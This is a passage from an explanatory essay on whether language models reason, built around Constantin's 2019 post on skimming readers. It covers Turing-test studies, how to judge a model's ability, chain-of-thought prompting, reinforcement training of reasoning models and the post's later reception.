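In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a test much closer to Turing's than Constantin's "autopilot" version is. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people online. In each round, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. A judge who guessed at random would mistake the machine for the person half the time.

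| Machine | Instructions | Share of rounds in which the judge took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a particular character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Play a particular character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Pass as human | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Pass as human | 36% |
| ELIZA | None (fixed rules) | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Pass as human | 21% |

The character was an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Playing it doubled GPT-4.5's success in the test, although the model's knowledge and reasoning ability had not changed. Keeping up a character is a skill that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, does not have, but it is a different skill from solving problems. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing.

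The judges were paying attention, since they knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine and were trying to identify it. Even so, they made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often based their decisions on style, such as a typo or a more human turn of phrase. Some judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something they thought an AI would have known. A machine could therefore lose by seeming too clever, which makes the test an odd measure of intelligence.

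*Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) still defends Turing's approach. Turing thought the question whether machines can think was too vague to discuss, and asked instead whether a machine could play its part well enough to satisfy a judge. Rapaport points out that people judge each other's intelligence by what they say and do, without inspecting anyone's neurons, and he sees no reason to demand more of a machine. He compares the judge's verdict to one in a television cooking contest, which depends partly on the judges' tastes.

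Rapaport thinks that language models satisfy "credulous" judges, who merely chat with them, but not yet "incredulous" experts, who probe aggressively for weaknesses. He borrows the distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He lists 18 requirements for the experts to consider. One is making plans and carrying them out, which he says language models cannot do, though they now do it routinely when they work as agents. Choosing what goes on the list also means deciding what intelligence is, a question that Turing wanted to avoid.

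Rapaport also recalls Turing's comparison with an oral exam, which can reveal whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Constantin's maths problem served as a very short exam, and it revealed differences between applicants that her friendly interviews had not.

### Judging a model's ability

Giving a model tasks with checkable answers is the obvious improvement on judging it by impression. The tasks should resemble the work the model will do, because success at one kind of task may not extend to another. They should also be new to the model. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged that ChatGPT might have seen some of their test questions in training, which would have inflated its scores.

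Samples used to judge a model's ability should be chosen at random from everything it produces. A model that writes a good story once in ten tries on average has a 65% chance of writing at least one in ten tries and a 93% chance in twenty-five, so a single good story is weak evidence of the model's ability unless the reader knows how many tries it took. Picking the best attempt is reasonable when answers are easy to check, for example when a computer can test every one, but the number of attempts still matters.

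Where no answer key exists, someone has to work out what each sentence claims, whether it is true, and whether it fits the rest. It also helps to know how well people would do. A LessWrong commenter remarked that political acceptance speeches don't make much sense anyway, and real C-students contradict themselves too. In a fair comparison, people get the same task, time and tools as the model, and the judges don't know who wrote what.

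A casual look can also make a system seem worse than it is. GPT-4o did slightly worse than ELIZA in Jones and Bergen's test, even though ELIZA couldn't answer a simple factual question. GPT-4.5 passed or failed depending on its instructions. Someone who tries an old or free model, or gives a good one a vague request, may learn very little about what the best models can do. Experienced readers can recognise a chatbot's answer by its overused words, but those words don't show whether the answer is correct.

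Rapaport quotes a January 2024 e-mail from Michael Seymour, who had asked ChatGPT for an anagram of "threads" ("hardest" is one). It offered "struther", which isn't a word and has eight letters. When Seymour pointed out that "threads" has no *u*, ChatGPT apologised and offered "struther" again. Yet he found that it could write a six-page paper on the origins of the Russian revolution that was hard to tell from a person's. Someone who saw it do only one of these tasks could have misjudged its ability at the other.

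## How the argument fared as language models improved

Near the end of her 2019 post, Constantin connects her observations about readers to a hypothesis that machine learning could do effortless pattern recognition but generally not effortful attention or explicit reasoning. This was a fair description of GPT-2, but it is no longer true of language models, which now work through long problems and have settled questions that mathematicians had been unable to resolve for decades.

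### The 2017 essay

The hypothesis comes from Constantin's *Distinctions in Types of Thought* (2017), which she labelled speculative. She suspected that the machine learning of the time was not addressing some functions of the human mind, and she tried to identify them by classifying kinds of thinking. She drew on the psychologist William James and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought nobody could write down rules for most of what skilled people do.

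The most important distinction for the later post is between effortful and effortless attention. The mind always picks out some things over others, sometimes automatically and sometimes only by trying. A fluent speaker notices a grammatical mistake without looking for it, while a beginner has to search. People can also focus without effort, as when a pianist is absorbed in a familiar piece. The neural networks of 2017 were best at recognising patterns and learning movements, which people do effortlessly once they have practised. Constantin guessed that the networks were doing effortless thinking.

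She also distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can state, from implicit knowledge, which they can only use. Newton's law of gravitation is explicit because it has only a few variables, and each corresponds to something real, such as a mass or a distance. A program that predicts the next word from the last few words may predict well, but it has a vast number of variables that mean nothing to a person. Constantin thought a lot of human cognition, including vision, might be more like the word predictor than Newton's law.

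Constantin thought machine-learning systems were unlikely to be much good at reasoning because they probably lacked awareness. In people, she thought, effortful attention requires awareness, and systematic thought usually involves effortful attention. She was fairly sure that machine-learning systems had no division between what they were aware of and what they weren't, so in effect they always operated on blindsight. People with blindsight sincerely say they can't see an object but can guess where it is much better than chance.

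The argument is weakest where it moves from people to machines. Constantin said she didn't know whether these requirements held in principle or only in practice. She did not rule out that machines would one day think as people do, and claimed "only that they're not doing so now". She also did not think older AI programs could reason just because they followed logical procedures, since programmers had written those procedures.

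### Pattern-matching all the way up

Some people who agreed that GPT-2 was a pattern-matcher thought that humans were too. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made this case in *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence*, and SSC Podcast (2019) released a recording of it four days before Constantin's post. A machine-learning researcher had told him that GPT-2 merely blended up the internet and served the resulting slurry. Alexander replied that everyone does this and humans just blend more finely.

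Alexander illustrated the point with plagiarists. A careless one copies a sentence, a better one changes a few words, and a still better one restructures the sentence. The best one understands the idea well enough to put it in any words they like, which is no longer considered plagiarism. He pointed out that GPT-2 had picked up skills nobody had set out to teach it, such as counting from one to five and turning a name into its acronym, and he expected it to be the same with reasoning.

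Alexander's boldest example was a proof of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. He imagined a text predictor with almost unlimited data and computing power. He argued that to predict the next step of any proof very well, it would need an internal model equivalent to mathematics itself, or to a mathematician's brain. Given the opening "P != NP", it would then produce a proof by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Alexander thought the predictor would still be a pattern-matcher, and that intelligence is itself pattern-matching.

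Constantin and Alexander agreed about GPT-2 and about much of everyday human thought, but disagreed about whether deliberate reasoning is a different activity or the same activity done better. Alexander's argument and Constantin's comparison of skimmers with bots have a similar gap, because two systems can produce similar text by different means. Alexander's thought experiment shows what a perfect predictor of proofs would need, but it doesn't show that training on ordinary text would ever produce one.

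A LessWrong reader asked Constantin whether she thought the gap was only a matter of scale, and whether researchers just had to find the right thing to increase, such as how long a model stayed coherent. Another reader suggested pairing GPT-2 with a second network that found flaws in reasoning, trained on 100,000 GPT-2 texts in which people had marked the errors. Someone replied that a network able to find such flaws would have to be much more complex than a language model.

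In *What's Your Cognitive Algorithm?* (2020), Raymond Arnold, one of LessWrong's organisers, watched himself think and decided that he mostly moved from one idea to a closely associated one, accepting it if it seemed good enough. Occasionally he also checked whether a recent thought was sloppy. He believed GPT-2 lacked this check because nothing in its training later penalised bad thinking. Having read Constantin's 2017 essay, he would not have been surprised if GPT-2 could do only effortless thinking, or if a larger version either developed deliberate thinking or turned out not to need it. A mathematician friend was more sceptical, and told him that students who string together mathematical buzzwords don't produce proofs.

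Alexander later used Constantin's post to support his own side. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* (2022), he answered the psychologist Gary Marcus, who thought GPT-3's silly mistakes showed that it had no model of the world. Alexander put some of Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3, though one child is a small sample. He asked whether the child also lacked a model of the world. He then cited Constantin for the claim that most adults make mistakes like GPT's, or gloss over them, unless they are concentrating hard. Her post supports only the part about glossing over mistakes, and its evidence is her own experience and that of a few acquaintances.

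Alexander also described the psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what colour the bears there were. The man said that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. Alexander took this to suggest that people build logical reasoning on top of weaker abilities, with help from their culture. But the man added that he would believe an old man who had been there and seen a white bear, which sounds more like a strict rule about evidence than an inability to reason.

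Alexander's better argument was from trends. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion, and GPT-3 reasoned noticeably better. He put the brain's equivalent at 100 trillion, an estimate he called "irresponsible". Given those figures, he argued, the failures of much smaller systems didn't show that a larger one would fail too. He gave scaling alone close to a 50% chance of being enough, and gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning.

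### Writing out the steps

Arnold gives a good example of the difference between answering at once and working in steps. A bat and a ball cost $2.25 together, and the bat costs $2.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that springs to mind is 25 cents. But then the bat would cost $2.25, and the two together would cost $2.50. If the ball costs *x* dollars, then

*x* + (*x* + 2.00) = 2.25

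2*x* = 0.25

*x* = 0.125

so the ball costs 12.5 cents. Arnold had changed the prices because he already knew the answer to the usual version of the puzzle.

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. If it has to answer immediately, all the work must fit into the computation before the first piece of the answer. If it writes out the steps, each result becomes part of the text it reads when producing the next piece. Once the model has written "2*x* = 0.25", it only has to halve a number.

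Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google showed how much this could help in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They put eight problems with worked solutions before a new problem, and the model imitated the format. Their largest model, with 540 billion parameters, solved 57% of a set of school maths problems this way, compared with 18% when the examples gave only the answers. The researchers had not changed the model, so some of its apparent inability to reason had come from the way people asked it questions.

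Models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters gained little or nothing, so GPT-2 was far too small to benefit. Small models often wrote fluent but illogical steps, which is babbling in Hanson's sense.

### Training on the answers

The next advance was to train models to reason in steps instead of just asking them to. OpenAI announced its first such model, o1, in September 2024. In *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the company reported results on the 2024 AIME, a difficult exam for American high-school students. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74% on average, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model.

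OpenAI said little about how it had trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer is already known, and a simple program checks the final answers. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. The size of the push depends on how each attempt compares with the rest of its group:

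advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. When fewer attempts are right, each right one gets a larger advantage, so training reinforces it more strongly.

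DeepSeek first tried this on a model that had not gone through a separate stage of training on people's worked solutions to such problems. It rewarded the model only for correct final answers, apart from a small reward for using the right format. The model's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its solutions grew longer, and it began stopping to go back over its work, much like the check for sloppy thinking that Arnold had found missing in GPT-2. The LessWrong reader who proposed a flaw-finding network had the right idea, but for maths problems the checker could be far simpler than anyone in that discussion expected. It only had to compare the final answer with the correct one, without understanding the reasoning.

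However, the method works only if the model already succeeds occasionally. If all eight attempts fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Learning to predict text had to bring the model to that point before rewards could make it more reliable. Alexander was therefore right that prediction would produce some ability to reason, though the largest gains came when developers added a different kind of training. Much of the benefit seems to come from models learning to use longer chains of steps well, with a smaller improvement in answers of a fixed length.

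By 2026, AI could do original mathematics. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

That is explicit reasoning by any ordinary standard, including Constantin's. Language models have passed the limit she described. She made the claim only about the machine learning of her day, so the later results don't show that she was wrong in 2019. Repeating the claim now, however, would be a mistake.

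### Effort in people and machines

Constantin's distinction is still somewhat useful for describing what models do. A reasoning model can answer at once or write thousands of words of reasoning first. Hard problems usually require this written reasoning, but models can do more and more without it.

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (December 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested how well models solve maths problems when they must answer immediately, with no written steps. He estimated how long a problem could take a typical AIME contestant before the model's success rate fell to 50%. For Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models at the time, the figure was about three and a half minutes, and it had been doubling roughly every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the contestants' times, so the figure is approximate.

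A problem that takes a good student three minutes clearly requires effortful thought from the student, but the model solves it about half the time without writing anything down. The tasks that take a person effort are therefore a poor guide to which ones a model must work out in writing. Even for one person, practice changes which tasks take effort. Constantin's fluent speaker notices errors at a glance that the same speaker, as a beginner, would have had to search for.

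It is less clear whether a model that writes out its steps is making an effort. Constantin describes effort as a kind of mental pressure, which people dislike and which raises their heart rate. A reasoning model does more computation on a hard problem, but it produces each word of its working the same way it produces any other word. Similarly, Arnold found that once he had remembered to do the actual maths, the steps of his algebra came mostly by quick association. Thinking of a good example for his essay was much harder. James thought that nobody could sustain voluntary attention for more than a few seconds, and that what people call sustained attention is a series of efforts to bring the mind back to the subject. If so, human reasoning may also consist largely of effortless steps, with occasional effort to keep them on course. Constantin thought that what people do when they try hard might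 be an open question, so it is difficult to say whether a machine does the same.

The link between awareness and reasoning is the part of the 2017 argument that has fared worst. Models now reason well, so either they are aware or reasoning doesn't require awareness. Their mathematical results can't show which, because a proof is equally good evidence of reasoning in either case. Someone sure that reasoning requires awareness could conclude that the models are aware, but Constantin's only grounds for the requirement came from people, and she did not know whether it held in principle. The simpler conclusion is that awareness and reasoning go together in people for reasons that need not apply to machines.

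### Reception after 2019

LessWrong readers returned to the post at the end of 2020, when the site reviewed posts from 2019. OpenAI had released GPT-3 by then. One reader nominated the post as one of those about GPT-2 "(and 3)" that had stuck with them most, and said it had helped them model what the system was doing. Another valued it as a reminder not to overestimate the intelligence of people who aren't paying attention. A third kept thinking about the title but wasn't sure it was true.

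The post tied for 23rd place out of 116 in the ranking by the site's more established voters. It is not in *The Engines of Cognition*, the collection LessWrong made from the review, although several lower-ranked essays are, including one about GPT-2 by the blogger Nostalgebraist. Two of Constantin's other essays ranked higher and were also left out, so its absence is probably weak evidence of what the editors thought of it.

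The essay gained new readers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Patrick McKenzie (2023), who writes about software and finance, recommended it on Twitter the following February as an excellent account of why people "overrate content-light writing". He noted that it focused on text from language models, but thought it "extremely relevant to a lot of human writing".
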